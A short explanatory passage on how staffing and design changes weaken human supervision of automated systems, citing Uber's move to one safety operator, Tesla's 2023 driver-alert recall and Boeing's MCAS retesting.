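| One person takes on more systems or duties | Detection takes longer, and errors wait for attention |
| A new alert or display | Supervisors rely on it and notice silent failures later |
| A backup is switched off | Late responses that used to be harmless now cause damage |

Uber went from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash. It reasoned that a new tablet made it simple enough for one person to record events while watching the road.

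Safety improvements can also need testing. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added alerts meant to keep drivers attentive while the car steered itself. Four months later, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update.

Repeating the old test is not always enough. In March 2016, when Boeing revised MCAS for flight at lower speeds, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a motion simulator and left its classification unchanged. The tests still did not include the faulty sensor or the warnings it caused.
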